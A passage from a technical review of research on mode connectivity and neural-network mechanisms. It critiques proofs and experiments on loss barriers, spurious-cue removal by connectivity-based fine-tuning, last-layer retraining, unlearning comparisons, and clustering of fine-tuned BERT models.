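Negative output weights would let the network fit the bands, but then the proof of Lemma 2 no longer works. Suppose two neurons have the same input weights, and their output weights are 1 and −1, so their contributions cancel. If both neurons' input weights change from w to −w along the line, both switch off on any input where w·x was positive, but the network's output doesn't change. There is therefore no barrier, even though the activation patterns differ. A repaired theorem would need a version of Lemma 2 that allows for this kind of cancellation.

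### The theorem is about the converse

If Theorem 1 could be repaired, it would show that two networks have a barrier between them when their mechanisms differ in complexity. This is a restricted form of the converse of the conjecture, which says that networks with a barrier between them have different mechanisms. From the absence of a barrier, the repaired theorem would let us infer only that the two networks do not rely on attributes of different complexity, not that they use the same mechanism.

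Lubana and colleagues nevertheless write that the theorem "verifies our claim" for mechanisms of different complexity. They then argue that different mechanisms of the same complexity will not matter in practice, and conclude that this "completes the result". But both parts of the argument assume that the networks use different mechanisms. Lemmas 2 to 4 do not address networks that use the same attribute, and a proof of the conjecture would have to show that some reordering of the neurons removes the barrier between two such networks.

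The theorem better fits the workshop version's claim that connected networks are similar. *Mechanistic Lens on Mode Connectivity* also concludes in its abstract that naive fine-tuning "is unable to induce relevant invariances" because it gives linearly connected solutions. Lubana and colleagues reversed the claim in the 2023 abstract and softened the conclusion about fine-tuning, but the only formal argument in the paper is for the workshop wording.

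### Corollary 1

Corollary 1 in the appendix does give the conjecture some support. Under this corollary, two networks can be linearly connected if the distance between their activation patterns is small. The distance compares the fraction of neurons active in each network on a given input. Lubana and colleagues add that if this distance is zero, the patterns must be the same up to a reordering, so the networks must be connectable. If networks with the same mechanism always had a distance of zero, the conjecture would follow for this setting.

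However, equal fractions do not imply matching patterns, because each input might need a different reordering. In an example with two neurons and three training inputs, network A has input weights (2, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, −1), and network B has (2, −1, −1) and (−1, 2, −1).

| Input | Label | Active in A | Active in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | first neuron | first neuron |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | first neuron | second neuron |
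| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | neither | neither |

Both networks output the correct label on all three inputs, and on each input they have the same number of active neurons, so the distance is zero. But A uses one neuron for both inputs with label 1, while B uses a separate neuron for each, and no reordering changes that. Halfway along the line, the network outputs ½ instead of 1 on the input (0, 1, 0). If we swap B's neurons first, the same error appears on (1, 0, 0) instead. Either way the mean squared loss rises from 0 to 1/12, so there is a barrier that reordering cannot remove.

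To be correct, the corollary must require the activation patterns themselves to match, as in the converse of Lemma 2. The network with a single hidden neuron is a counterexample to Lubana and colleagues' claim that this extends easily beyond their simplified network, so that any two minimizers with the same activation patterns can be connected after a reordering. Its neuron is active on exactly the same inputs with weights (1, 1) as with (4, ¼), but there is still a barrier between the two. Once the output weights can vary, or there is a second hidden layer, the output depends on products of weights and no longer changes at a constant rate along the line between the networks.

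### The experiment with matched pairs

The appendix also contains an experiment on the easy and hard attributes, with the control that the image experiments lacked. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on the same kind of data as in the simplicity-bias experiment, then measured the loss along the lines between them on 10,000 inputs in which both attributes were predictive.

- There was no barrier between a network trained on the easy attribute alone and one trained on both, even without reordering. Because of the simplicity bias, both relied on the easy attribute.
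- Two networks trained on the hard attribute from different random starting weights could be connected after reordering.
- Between a network that relied on the easy attribute and one that relied on the hard attribute, there was a barrier both before and after reordering.

The first two results support the conjecture, because networks with the same mechanism were connected. The third supports the converse, that connected networks have the same mechanism. Poor alignment is less likely to explain the barrier between the mixed pairs, because the matched pairs had no barrier after the same procedure. This is better evidence than the lemmas provide, though it comes from one kind of artificial data and one small architecture. It is also separate from the theorem, because networks of the form used in the proof could not have fitted the hard attribute exactly.

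### Different mechanisms of the same complexity

Theorem 1 does not cover networks that rely on different attributes of equal complexity. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that such networks could have similar activation patterns and no barrier between them. Their example is a linear system y = Wx, where every point on the line between two solutions is also a solution, whatever features they use.

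The linear boat classifier is an example of this. The loss is zero everywhere on the line between the network with weights (1, 0), which uses only the shape s, and the network with weights (0, 1), which uses only the background b. When the background is flipped, the first network is always right and the second is always wrong, but there is still no barrier between them. The loss at a fraction t of the way from the first to the second is 4t², which stays below the straight line between the end losses.

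The exception remains when the networks have ReLU neurons. Let the label y be 0 or 1, let the shape s and background b both equal y in the training data, and take two networks of the form used in the proof. Every neuron has input weights (1, 0) in the first network and (0, 1) in the second. Their activation patterns agree on all the training inputs, and the loss is zero everywhere on the line between them. On the counterfactual input (1, 0), where the shape indicates label 1 and the background label 0, the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

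Lubana and colleagues consider this possibility "viable in theory" but not feasible in practice. Gradient-based training tends towards the solution that separates the classes by the widest margin, and that solution uses all the equally simple attributes at once. The first network would then already have learned every relevant mechanism, so a second network trained on other data would have nothing new to learn.

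The argument does not account for networks that use both attributes, which is a different mechanism from using one. In the boat example, training from weights of zero on data where the shape s and the background b both predict the label gives the weights (½, ½). Training on data where only the background is predictive gives (0, 1). Randomizing the shape changes the loss of the first network but not of the second, so they are mechanistically dissimilar. The weights add up to 1 everywhere on the line between them, so the loss on the original data is zero throughout. Both networks come from ordinary training on two versions of a dataset, as did the dissimilar pairs in the planted-cue experiments. The exception can therefore arise through training as well as from weights set by hand, at least in linear networks. Whether it also occurs in larger trained networks is a question for experiments.

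### Curved paths between different mechanisms

According to the paper's Proposition 2, a continuous path without a barrier, which may be curved, joins two mechanistically dissimilar minimizers on the same dataset if the network is sufficiently overparameterized, meaning it has more neurons than the task requires.

The proof in the appendix relies on a theorem about adding one neuron to each layer, which Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) proved in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*. Lubana and colleagues summarize the theorem as showing that any two zero-loss minimizers are connected. They add that the result does not depend on the distribution of the data, so it must also cover minimizers that use entirely different mechanisms.

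Readers who discussed the proof online objected that the result it borrows excludes networks with different mechanisms by assumption. Şimşek and colleagues assume that the smallest network that can reach zero loss has only one solution, up to a reordering of the neurons. If one minimal network relied on shape and another on background, no reordering could turn one into the other, and the assumption would be false.

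Şimşek and colleagues prove that the connected set contains all the zero-loss networks, but only for networks with one hidden layer and under the assumption that the inputs cover the whole input space. Under that assumption, two zero-loss networks give the same output on every possible input, including every counterfactual one, so they cannot be mechanistically dissimilar. Different mechanisms are possible only because the training data leave part of the input space uncovered. For finite datasets, Şimşek and colleagues point to a construction in which an overparameterized ReLU network with one hidden layer has isolated minima.

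The appendix also cites *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019), whose theorem does cover minimizers with different mechanisms. It shows that, for any finite set of distinct training inputs, all the networks with a loss below a given level form one connected region. But it needs a very wide network. With activations similar to leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero, the first hidden layer must have at least twice as many neurons as there are training examples, and the later layers must get steadily narrower. Lubana and colleagues mention the narrowing but not the width. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the first layer would need at least 100,000 neurons. With ordinary ReLU, every hidden layer would have to be that wide.

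Nguyen (2021), in *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, lowered the requirement for the first layer from 2N to N + 1, where N is now the number of training examples. The proof moves one network towards the other through a series of steps that never raise the loss:

1. Adjust the first layer until the neurons' responses to the N examples are as varied as possible, so that N of the neurons have linearly independent lists of responses.
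2. With N + 1 neurons, at least one list is a combination of the others. Shift that neuron's output weights onto the others, which leaves the output unchanged and makes the neuron idle.
3. Use the idle neuron to replace the first layer's neurons one at a time with those of the other network.
4. Once the first layers agree, connect the remaining layers, which is possible because the responses they receive are linearly independent.

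The spare neuron has the same function here as the third neuron in the network for |x|, where it made swapping the other two possible. Nguyen also shows that N neurons can be too few for a network with one hidden layer. That counterexample needs as many linearly independent label vectors as hidden neurons, so with ten classes it applies only to networks with at most ten hidden neurons. It does not show that the minima of realistic classifiers are disconnected.

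Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave a more practical condition than width in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*. They proved that two ReLU networks are connected by a low-loss path if each can lose half the neurons in every layer with little change in loss. With one hidden layer, the path first makes half of network A's neurons idle and gives them the input weights of the half that network B needs. It then gradually shifts the output weights from A's half to B's. During this shift the network outputs (1−t)f_A(x) + t·f_B(x), a weighted average of the two networks' outputs. Standard losses are convex in the output, so the loss of this average never exceeds the same weighted average of the two losses.

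The blend works just as well if A relies on shape and B on background. For an image of a boat on water, the two networks give the same answer, so every blend is correct. For a boat on a road, they disagree, and the blend's answer changes from A's to B's along the path. This gives Proposition 2 a sound basis for networks that still work without half their neurons, a condition that can be checked for any given pair. For the ResNet-18 and VGG-13 networks with planted cues, the direct evidence for curved connectivity is still the quadratic curves that Lubana and colleagues fitted between them.

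## Fine-tuning a network away from a cue

The experiments described so far compared networks from separate training runs. Lubana and colleagues also trained networks on images with a cue, fine-tuned them on images without one, and measured the barrier between the two versions of each network and the change in its behaviour. This is a better test of the two inferences than pairing cue-trained with cue-free networks, because the design does not fix the result in advance. Fine-tuning could have removed the reliance on the cue without producing a barrier, or produced a barrier without removing the reliance.

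### Small and large learning rates

Lubana and colleagues first trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 networks on the datasets with planted cues. They then trained each network for another 100 passes through the original photographs, without cues. They started this training at a small, medium or large learning rate, which sets how far SGD moves the weights at each step, and divided the rate by ten after 40 passes and again after 80. They then aligned the neurons of each network before and after this additional training, and tested networks along the line between the two on the same four versions of the test images as before.

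Fine-tuning at a small or medium learning rate generally produced no barrier on images with the cue. The fine-tuned network also responded to the counterfactual images much as the original did, so it still relied on the cue after 100 passes through clean data. Fine-tuning at a large rate produced a barrier, and the network then ignored the cue. When every image in the first stage had carried the cue, even a small rate produced a barrier and changed the network's behaviour. A network trained only on such images had learned to ignore the photographs, so it had learned nothing useful for the clean data.

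Even a lot of clean data can leave the cue in place, because an image without a box gives SGD no information about how the network responds to boxes. In the linear boat classifier, which outputs w₁s + w₂b for shape s and background b, we can represent a missing background by b = 0. The gradient of the loss with respect to w₂ is proportional to b, so it is zero on every clean image, and no learning rate would change w₂. In a deep network, the same neurons may respond to both boxes and photographs. Steps that improve the response to photographs can then disturb the response to boxes, and larger steps presumably disturb it more.

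These results agree with both inferences, since barriers and changed behaviour appeared together or not at all. However, the learning rate could have caused both. A network whose weights hardly move will not acquire a barrier or change its behaviour, and one whose weights move a long way may do both for unrelated reasons. Lubana and colleagues liken fine-tuning at a large rate to training from scratch, and Frankle and colleagues found barriers between networks trained separately on the same data, though they did not align the networks. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) also reports that large rates discourage reliance on cues when the intended features predict the label perfectly and the cue does so imperfectly.

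A useful control would be to fine-tune at a large learning rate on images that still have the cue. If the network still relied on the cue but there was a barrier between it and the original network after alignment, the pair would be a counterexample to Conjecture 1, which claims that a barrier implies different mechanisms. The runs with a perfect cue are a partial control, because they produced a barrier even at a small learning rate. But those networks were at chance level on clean images when fine-tuning started, so their weights probably also had to move further.

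Lubana and colleagues also suggest that fine-tuning has to cross a loss barrier to reach a mechanism of different complexity. A barrier on the straight line between two networks doesn't show this, because SGD need not move in a straight line, and their own quadratic curves join such networks at low loss. Their practical warning that fine-tuning on clean data can leave a network reliant on a cue is better supported. They tested the fine-tuned networks on counterfactual images, so the warning doesn't depend on inferences from loss barriers.

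### Connectivity-based fine-tuning

If a barrier implies different mechanisms, then one way to change a network's mechanism might be to push the network to a place where there is a barrier between it and its old weights. Lubana and colleagues built a method on this idea, connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT). It starts from the cue-trained network θ_C and uses a small set of clean images, D_NC, together with the original training data, D_C. The new weights θ minimize

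L_CE(θ; D_NC) + L_B + (1/K)·L_I,

where K is the number of classes. L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p, with p the probability that the network gives to the correct label.

The first term trains the network to classify the clean images. The second is the barrier term:

L_B = mean over t of |λ − L_CE((1−t)θ + tθ_C; D_C)|, with λ = 1.

Each step picks a random point on the line between the new and old networks, measures its loss on the cued data, and adjusts θ to bring that loss closer to 1. A loss of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 37% for the correct label. Cross-entropy has no maximum, so without a target the loss could grow indefinitely.

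The third is the invariance term. Let r(x) be the list of activations in the network's last hidden layer for an image x. Then

L_I = sum over classes k of ‖mean of r(x) over class k in D_C − mean of r(x) over class k in D_NC‖².

This term reduces the difference between the average activations for, say, photographs of cats with the cue and photographs of cats without it. Because it compares averages, it does not require two versions of the same photograph.

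For the main test, Lubana and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on 47,500 images, some with a cue, and kept the remaining 2,500 as the clean set. CBFT ran for 20 passes with an initial learning rate of 0.01. They compared it with three alternatives:

- ordinary fine-tuning on the clean images, at a medium rate (0.01) or a small one (0.001)
- last-layer retraining, which freezes the rest of the network and trains a new final layer on the clean images
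- linear probing then fine-tuning, which retrains the last layer in the same way and then fine-tunes the whole network, to limit the damage that a random final layer would do to the existing features.

They left out ordinary fine-tuning at a large rate. It made the networks largely invariant to the cue, but with so few images, accuracy on clean photographs was often poor. The results for CIFAR-10 with a box in 60% of the training images were as follows (accuracy in per cent):

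| Method | Cue removed | Cue kept | Cue randomized | Photograph randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Fine-tuning, small rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Last-layer retraining | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 70.6 | 88.1 | 21.0 | 70.7 |
| CBFT | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |

A network that does not use the box should have the same accuracy in the first three columns and about 10% in the last. Only CBFT comes close to this pattern. Fine-tuning at a small learning rate gives slightly better accuracy on clean images, but the network's predictions still follow a misplaced box most of the time.

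On CIFAR-10, medium-rate fine-tuning worked better when the cue had been more common in training. As the share of training images with a box rose from 60% to 90%, accuracy with a randomized box rose from 23.6% to 49.6%. This fits the result for perfect cues, since networks that had seen fewer clean images had more left to learn from the photographs. Accuracy did not rise steadily on the other two datasets.

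CBFT was much less successful on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. In CIFAR-100, the colour and position of the box together identify the class. With 80% of the images marked, the network's accuracy was 34.6% without the box and 69.3% with it, so it still relied heavily on the cue. With the box on a random photograph, accuracy was 27.9%, where chance is 1%. Lubana and colleagues describe the representations that CBFT produces as completely invariant to the presence of cues, which is close to true for CIFAR-10 but not for CIFAR-100.

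The comparison also favors CBFT because its barrier and invariance terms use the cued images, while the other methods learn only from the 2,500 clean ones. A method trained on both kinds of image can learn how they differ even without a barrier term. The ablations, in which Lubana and colleagues removed one term of the loss at a time, are therefore a fairer test of what the barrier term does.

### What each term contributes

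These are the results for networks trained with a cue in 80% of the images. Medium-rate fine-tuning is included for comparison because it starts at the same learning rate as CBFT.

| Dataset | Method | Cue removed | Cue kept | Cue randomized | Photograph randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning, medium rate | 71.3 | 97.7 | 37.6 | 63.6 |
| | CBFT without barrier term | 71.6 | 89.9 | 66.3 | 23.5 |
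| | CBFT without invariance term | 69.3 | 64.8 | 68.1 | 9.72 |
| | CBFT | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 9.68 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fine-tuning, medium rate | 33.6 | 99.0 | 11.4 | 90.5 |
| | CBFT without barrier term | 34.6 | 99.9 | 11.3 | 95.1 |
| | CBFT without invariance term | 34.1 | 70.2 | 23.5 | 36.7 |
| | CBFT | 34.6 | 69.3 | 23.0 | 27.9 |
| Dominoes | Fine-tuning, medium rate | 74.1 | 95.7 | 41.7 | 61.3 |
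| | CBFT without barrier term | 74.5 | 93.3 | 63.5 | 30.1 |
| | CBFT without invariance term | 71.3 | 20.1 | 22.2 | 6.92 |
| | CBFT | 70.8 | 69.7 | 65.9 | 11.9 |

On CIFAR-10, either term alone gives most of the improvement with a randomized box. But without the barrier term, the network gains 18 points when the box is in the right place, so it still uses the box.

On CIFAR-100, nearly all of the reduction in the network's reliance on the cue comes from the barrier term. With the invariance term alone, the network relies on the cue as heavily as it does after ordinary fine-tuning. This can happen because the box always agrees with the photograph in the cued data. If a network responds to a cat's box as it does to a picture of a cat, its activations can be the same for cats with and without the box. The invariance term is then zero, even though the box alone would be enough for the network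 to output "cat". The invariance term could penalize this only with images in which the box and the photograph disagree, and CBFT uses none.

On Dominoes, the invariance term accounts for most of the improvement in accuracy when the clothing is random. With the cue in 70% of the images, removing the barrier term raised this accuracy from 59.2% to 65.8%. A network fine-tuned with the barrier term alone does well on plain photographs but very badly on any photograph with clothing attached.

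Lubana and colleagues attribute such failures to the network becoming anti-correlated with the cue. The barrier term rewards a high loss on cued images, and the network can get one by detecting the cue and avoiding the class it indicates. Such a network depends on the cue as much as the original did. The invariance term discourages this, because avoiding the indicated class would make the activations for cued cats differ from those for clean cats.

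If the network failed only because it avoids the class that the cue indicates, randomizing the cue should raise its accuracy. With ten classes, a random cue indicates a wrong class nine times out of ten, and avoiding a wrong class does no harm. The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation. Without the invariance term, the network is slightly more accurate with a random box (68.1%) than with a correctly placed one (64.8%). On Dominoes, accuracy is about equally low with matching clothing (20.1%) and random clothing (22.2%), so that network mostly fails whenever the picture contains any clothing. Its accuracy with a random photograph (6.92%) is below chance, so it may also avoid the class that the clothing indicates, but this accounts for little of the lost accuracy.

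### Whether the barrier changes the mechanism

Lubana and colleagues take the success of CBFT as further support for Conjecture 1. But the barrier term uses the cued images, and the old network's low loss on them comes largely from the cue. Raising the loss on these images directly discourages use of the cue, whether or not the loss forms a barrier.

Fine-tuning starts with θ equal to θ_C, so the line between them is a single point and the barrier term simply raises the network's own loss on the cued images. Later, the line has some length, but the term still acts mainly near the new network. By the chain rule, the gradient at point t is multiplied by 1−t, which falls from 1 at the new network to 0 at θ_C. Lubana and colleagues drew t from a bell curve centred on ½ to put the barrier in the middle, but the curve is so wide that points at the ends are still about 60% as likely as points in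 the middle. Together, the two factors put nearly three-quarters of the weight on the half of the line closer to the new network.

Near t = 0, the term pushes the new network's own loss on the cued data towards 1. To the extent that this succeeds, the new network is not a minimizer on those data, so Conjecture 1, which concerns two minimizers on the same dataset, does not apply to the pair.

The barrier term also doesn't account for reordering of the neurons. In principle, reordering a network's neurons could satisfy the term without changing the network's behaviour, as in the example of the two networks for |x|. SGD is unlikely to find this solution in a short run that starts from θ_C, though.

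To distinguish the two explanations, one could replace the barrier term with |1 − L_CE(θ; D_C)|, which depends only on the new network. If this worked as well as CBFT, the barrier would be incidental. If it worked much worse, that would be evidence that the loss between the networks matters. Lubana and colleagues do not report this test. They also do not report the loss along the line between the CBFT networks and the originals, so their results do not show how large a barrier the method produced.

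There seems to be no published replication of CBFT that could settle the matter. *AI Alignment* (2023), a broad survey, describes the method as promising but adds no new test. It also repeats the argument that because barriers imply different mechanisms, simple fine-tuning may not remove a cue. That conclusion would need the converse, that different mechanisms imply barriers.

### Retraining only the last layer

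The poor result for last-layer retraining is surprising because Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, who proposed the method in 2022, reported that it was enough to make networks robust to spurious correlations on natural benchmarks. According to *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), the method depends on the network having already learned both the intended features and the cue during ordinary training, with its last layer relying too heavily on the cue.

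The network trained on CIFAR-10 with 60% of the images marked classified 71.6% of the clean photographs correctly after last-layer retraining. It must therefore have had useful features for them, so a lack of intended features does not explain the result. A more likely explanation is that the clean images had no box, so retraining did not penalize the new last layer for using features that respond to boxes. If a neuron responds both to cats and to the box that stands for cats, retraining on clean photographs teaches the last layer to rely on it.

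Clean data can instead contain the cue at random, so that it no longer predicts the label. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) used such data in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* to find out which layers are responsible for a shortcut. In one of their datasets, each CIFAR-10 photograph has a handwritten digit blended into a corner. The digit is random in the clean version and almost always indicates the class in the skewed version. They divided each network into six blocks and simultaneously trained some on clean data and the others on skewed data, so that the blocks could adapt to one another.

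Most of the networks started from weights trained on ImageNet. Training on the skewed photographs with digits raised ResNet-18's error on clean test images from 4.3% to 25.3%. Retraining only the last layer on clean data removed 76% of this increase, leaving an error of about 9%. Across three datasets and four architectures, it removed between 67% and 88% of the increase. These results are much closer to the reported success of last-layer retraining than to its failure in the CBFT experiments. Pretraining on ImageNet may also have helped by supplying good features in advance. Nobody seems to have retrained the last layer of the planted-box networks on images with boxes in random places, which would show how much the choice of clean data matters.

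Layers before the last one also contributed to the shortcut. On the photographs with digits, Tsoy and Konstantinov found that training a single block on clean data removed at most 76% of the added error. That maximum was for a middle block of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. A single block trained on skewed data among clean-trained blocks brought back at most 10%. Earlier blocks mostly made the cue available, while later ones, especially the last layer, mostly underused the intended features. Where a network encoded the cue depended mainly on the dataset and the architecture. The digits tended to be encoded early, while a link between gender and hair colour in photographs of faces was encoded late. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that methods which treat layers differently should be designed for a particular dataset and architecture.

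Their experiment also bears on whether the absence of a barrier implies a shared mechanism, although they did not measure barriers. The fully skewed network and its counterpart with a clean-trained last layer differ only in their last-layer weights. The features are therefore fixed along the line between the two networks, and the outputs are linear in the last layer's weights. Because cross-entropy loss is convex in those outputs, the loss along this line can never exceed the linear interpolation between the two networks' losses, on any dataset. If both networks count as minimizers on the skewed training data, they are linearly connected, yet one makes far more errors than the other when the digit is random.

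### Barriers between unlearned models

The first step of CBFT, which lowers the loss on clean images while raising it on cued ones, resembles GradDiff, a machine unlearning method. Unlearning aims to remove the influence of some training data, the forget set, without retraining the model on the rest, the retain set. GradDiff does this by lowering the loss on the retain set and raising it on the forget set. Unlearning also raises the question of whether two models reached the same result in the same way.

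Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, compare unlearned models by how networks on a path between them perform on both sets. For two unlearned models θ₁ and θ₂ and a path φ(t), they require

L(φ(t); retain set) ≤ (1−t)L(θ₁; retain set) + tL(θ₂; retain set),

L(φ(t); forget set) ≥ (1−t)L(θ₁; forget set) + tL(θ₂; forget set).

On the forget set, a barrier is therefore a dip in loss, where a network between two unlearned models remembers more of the set than they do. These definitions use loss, but Cheng and Amiri report barriers as changes in benchmark scores beyond the worse of the two ends, so their sizes cannot be compared with those of the loss barriers in the image experiments. They also do not describe aligning the networks' neurons. This matters less for two models unlearned from the same original, which probably keep much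 the same neuron order, than for a model retrained from scratch.

Cheng and Amiri used the test to ask whether unlearning imitates retraining without the forget set. For most methods, the measures of forgetting changed unevenly along the straight line between a retrained model and an unlearned one, even when the two models were about equally useful on other tasks. The exception was negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a language model to disprefer its answers about the forget set. They conclude that only NPO, of the methods tested, is mechanistically similar to retraining.

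These conclusions need both inferences. They cite Lubana and colleagues for the claim that linearly connected models share mechanisms, which would support the conclusion about NPO. The conclusion about the other methods needs Conjecture 1 and a matched pair for comparison, such as two models retrained with different random seeds. They do not describe such a pair.

The results for gradient ascent show that a smooth path can be weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set and does nothing to protect the retain set. On one benchmark, smooth paths on the forget set connected gradient ascent to every other method, and Cheng and Amiri infer that all the methods handle the forgotten data in similar ways. But the models differed greatly on the retain set. Two models may both fail on the forgotten data because one has lost that knowledge and the other has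 lost nearly all its knowledge.

Smooth paths can also join models that have not forgotten much. When Cheng and Amiri increased the forget set from 1% to 10% of the data, the largest barrier between unlearned versions of a model with a billion weights fell from 18.1 to 2.9. With the larger forget set, the largest barrier for a model with eight billion weights was zero. Cheng and Amiri note that this smoothness came with worse unlearning.

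Behaviour can also vary along a smooth path. With RMU, another unlearning method, scores for memorized text, forgotten knowledge and retained knowledge stayed nearly constant along a path between two models. On the same path, Cheng and Amiri's privacy leakage score, which they use to judge whether a model still reveals what it was trained on, swung between −100 and +100. They describe such models as lying in one basin, but they use "basin" for any region connected by a smooth path. This example therefore does not show that models joined by a barrier-free straight line differ in the same way.

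Other researchers look at which weights changed rather than at the path between models. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) studies whether a model will recover its forgotten knowledge when it is fine-tuned again. Its measure depends on whether unlearning changed the weights that matter most for the forget set and spared those that matter for the retain set, because the total distance from the original model does not show which of these weights changed.

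## Fine-tuned language models that split into groups

In the experiments with planted cues, the researchers chose which networks would rely on a shortcut. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied text classifiers that came to rely on different shortcuts by chance. They measured the loss along the lines between pairs of models, grouped the models by the shape of those loss curves, and checked whether the groups made different mistakes. Their comparison includes pairs of models that behave alike, which the main image experiments lacked.

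### A hundred runs from one checkpoint

All the models started from BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018 after training it to fill in missing words in text. To turn BERT into a classifier, researchers add a final layer with random weights and fine-tune the whole network on labelled examples. The runs on a given task differed only in the order of the examples and, for most tasks, the starting weights of the final layer.

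McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had already fine-tuned a hundred such models on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and the model has to decide whether the premise entails (implies) the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. All hundred models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary validation examples, and on average two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of them.

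McCoy and Linzen had also helped to build HANS, a diagnostic set for three shortcuts that models trained on MNLI are likely to learn:

| Shortcut | What the model assumes | A pair that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. |
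| Constituent | A premise entails any complete grammatical unit in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. |

In all three pairs the premise does not entail the hypothesis, but a model that uses the shortcut predicts entailment. HANS also contains pairs for which the shortcuts give the right answer, and the models did very well on those. On the lexical-overlap pairs for which the shortcut fails, known as HANS-LO, the models' accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% and averaged 28%. Random guessing would give 50%, because HANS merges "contradicts" and "neither" into one answer. On pairs that only swap subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

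McCoy and colleagues suspected that the loss surface has many equally attractive local minima, and that small chance differences determine which one a training run reaches. They did not examine the loss surface, but Juneja and colleagues did, using the same hundred models.

### Two more tasks

Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned another hundred BERT models on QQP, a set of 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, to decide whether the two questions in each pair are duplicates. The diagnostic set, PAWS-QQP, contains questions with reordered words, which can change the meaning. For example, a question about flying from Oslo to Rome and one about flying from Rome to Oslo can use the same words, but they are not duplicates.

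For the third task, Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned 48 models on CoLA, which contains acceptable and unacceptable English sentences from linguistics papers, such as "Betsy buttered the toast" and "Betsy buttered at the toast". The diagnostic set takes its sentences from different papers. It tests whether a model can judge unfamiliar constructions, not whether it uses a particular shortcut. For CoLA, they used a different training script, which varied only the order of the data. They chose it because it produced more pronounced barriers, so the CoLA results are weak evidence of how often barriers arise in general.

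### Barriers between the best and worst models

Juneja and colleagues first took the five models with the highest HANS-LO accuracy and the five with the lowest. For each pair, they measured the loss at intervals of one tenth along the line between the models, using 512 random validation examples from MNLI. They found a barrier between high-scoring and low-scoring models, but none between two high-scoring models or two low-scoring ones.

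The matched pairs show that fine-tuning BERT twice on MNLI does not by itself produce a barrier. Differences in neuron order probably don't explain the barriers either, since all the models started from the same pretrained weights. When Juneja and colleagues applied the alignment methods of Ainsworth and co-authors within each attention head (a part of a transformer layer), the best match left every neuron in place. They acknowledge that they may have missed some reorderings.

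They call the high-scoring models "generalizing" and the low-scoring ones "heuristic". These labels are relative, since even the best of the hundred models was right on only 55% of the HANS-LO pairs.

### The convexity gap

To sort all hundred models, Juneja and colleagues needed a measure of distance between any two. Barrier height, in the version that subtracts a straight line between the end losses, has a drawback here. Averaging two fine-tuned models often lowers the validation loss, and a dip in the loss can hide a rise in the middle of it. They therefore used the convexity gap, which is the greatest barrier height on any part of the path:

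CG(θ₁, θ₂) = max over all θ, θ′ on the line from θ₁ to θ₂ of BH(θ, θ′),

where BH is barrier height. An invented loss curve shows the difference:

| Position t | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Suppose the loss changes linearly between these points. It never exceeds the end losses of 0.40, so the barrier height is zero. But between t = ¼ and t = ¾ the loss rises from 0.10 to 0.30 and returns to 0.10. That is a barrier of 0.20, so the convexity gap of the whole path is 0.20. Geometrically, the gap is the greatest height of the curve above a string stretched tightly along its underside.

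The convexity gap is never smaller than the barrier height, because the whole path is one of the segments over which the gap is measured. Two models can be linearly connected in the usual sense and still have a large convexity gap, as in the example. Juneja and colleagues prefer the gap because they want to know whether two models lie on the slopes of the same valley. In the example the two models do not, because each lies above a separate dip.

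Juneja and colleagues define an ε-convex basin as a set of models in which any weighted average of any number of models has a loss at most ε above the same weighted average of their losses. The convexity gap between any two models in the basin is therefore at most ε. But small gaps between all pairs don't guarantee that the models form such a basin, because three models can be connected in pairs while the average of all three has a high loss. Juneja and colleagues saw a small rise in loss in the middle of the triangle between three models from the same end of the HANS-LO ranking, and a larger rise when the three came from both ends.

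### Sorting the models into groups

A hundred models make 4,950 pairs. Juneja and colleagues calculated the convexity gap for each pair and applied spectral clustering, which works roughly as follows:

1. Convert the gaps into similarities, so that a small gap means a high similarity.
2. Give each model a position w in a space with few dimensions, so that similar models lie close together. The coordinates come from the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the similarities.
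3. Divide the positions into two clusters with centres c₁ and c₂.

Each model then has a score, ‖w − c₁‖ − ‖w − c₂‖, which measures how much closer it is to one centre than to the other. None of these steps uses the diagnostic sets, so the method does not guarantee a relationship between the scores and HANS accuracy. However, the procedure always returns two groups, even if the models do not naturally form two. The evidence that they do is that plots of the gaps show blocks of well-connected BERT models for MNLI and QQP.

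The smaller MNLI group had 12 models and the smaller CoLA group had one. The average results were:

| Test | Measure | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary validation | accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| HANS-LO | accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP, ordinary validation | F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| PAWS-QQP | F1 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, ordinary validation | MCC | 0.601 | 0.600 |
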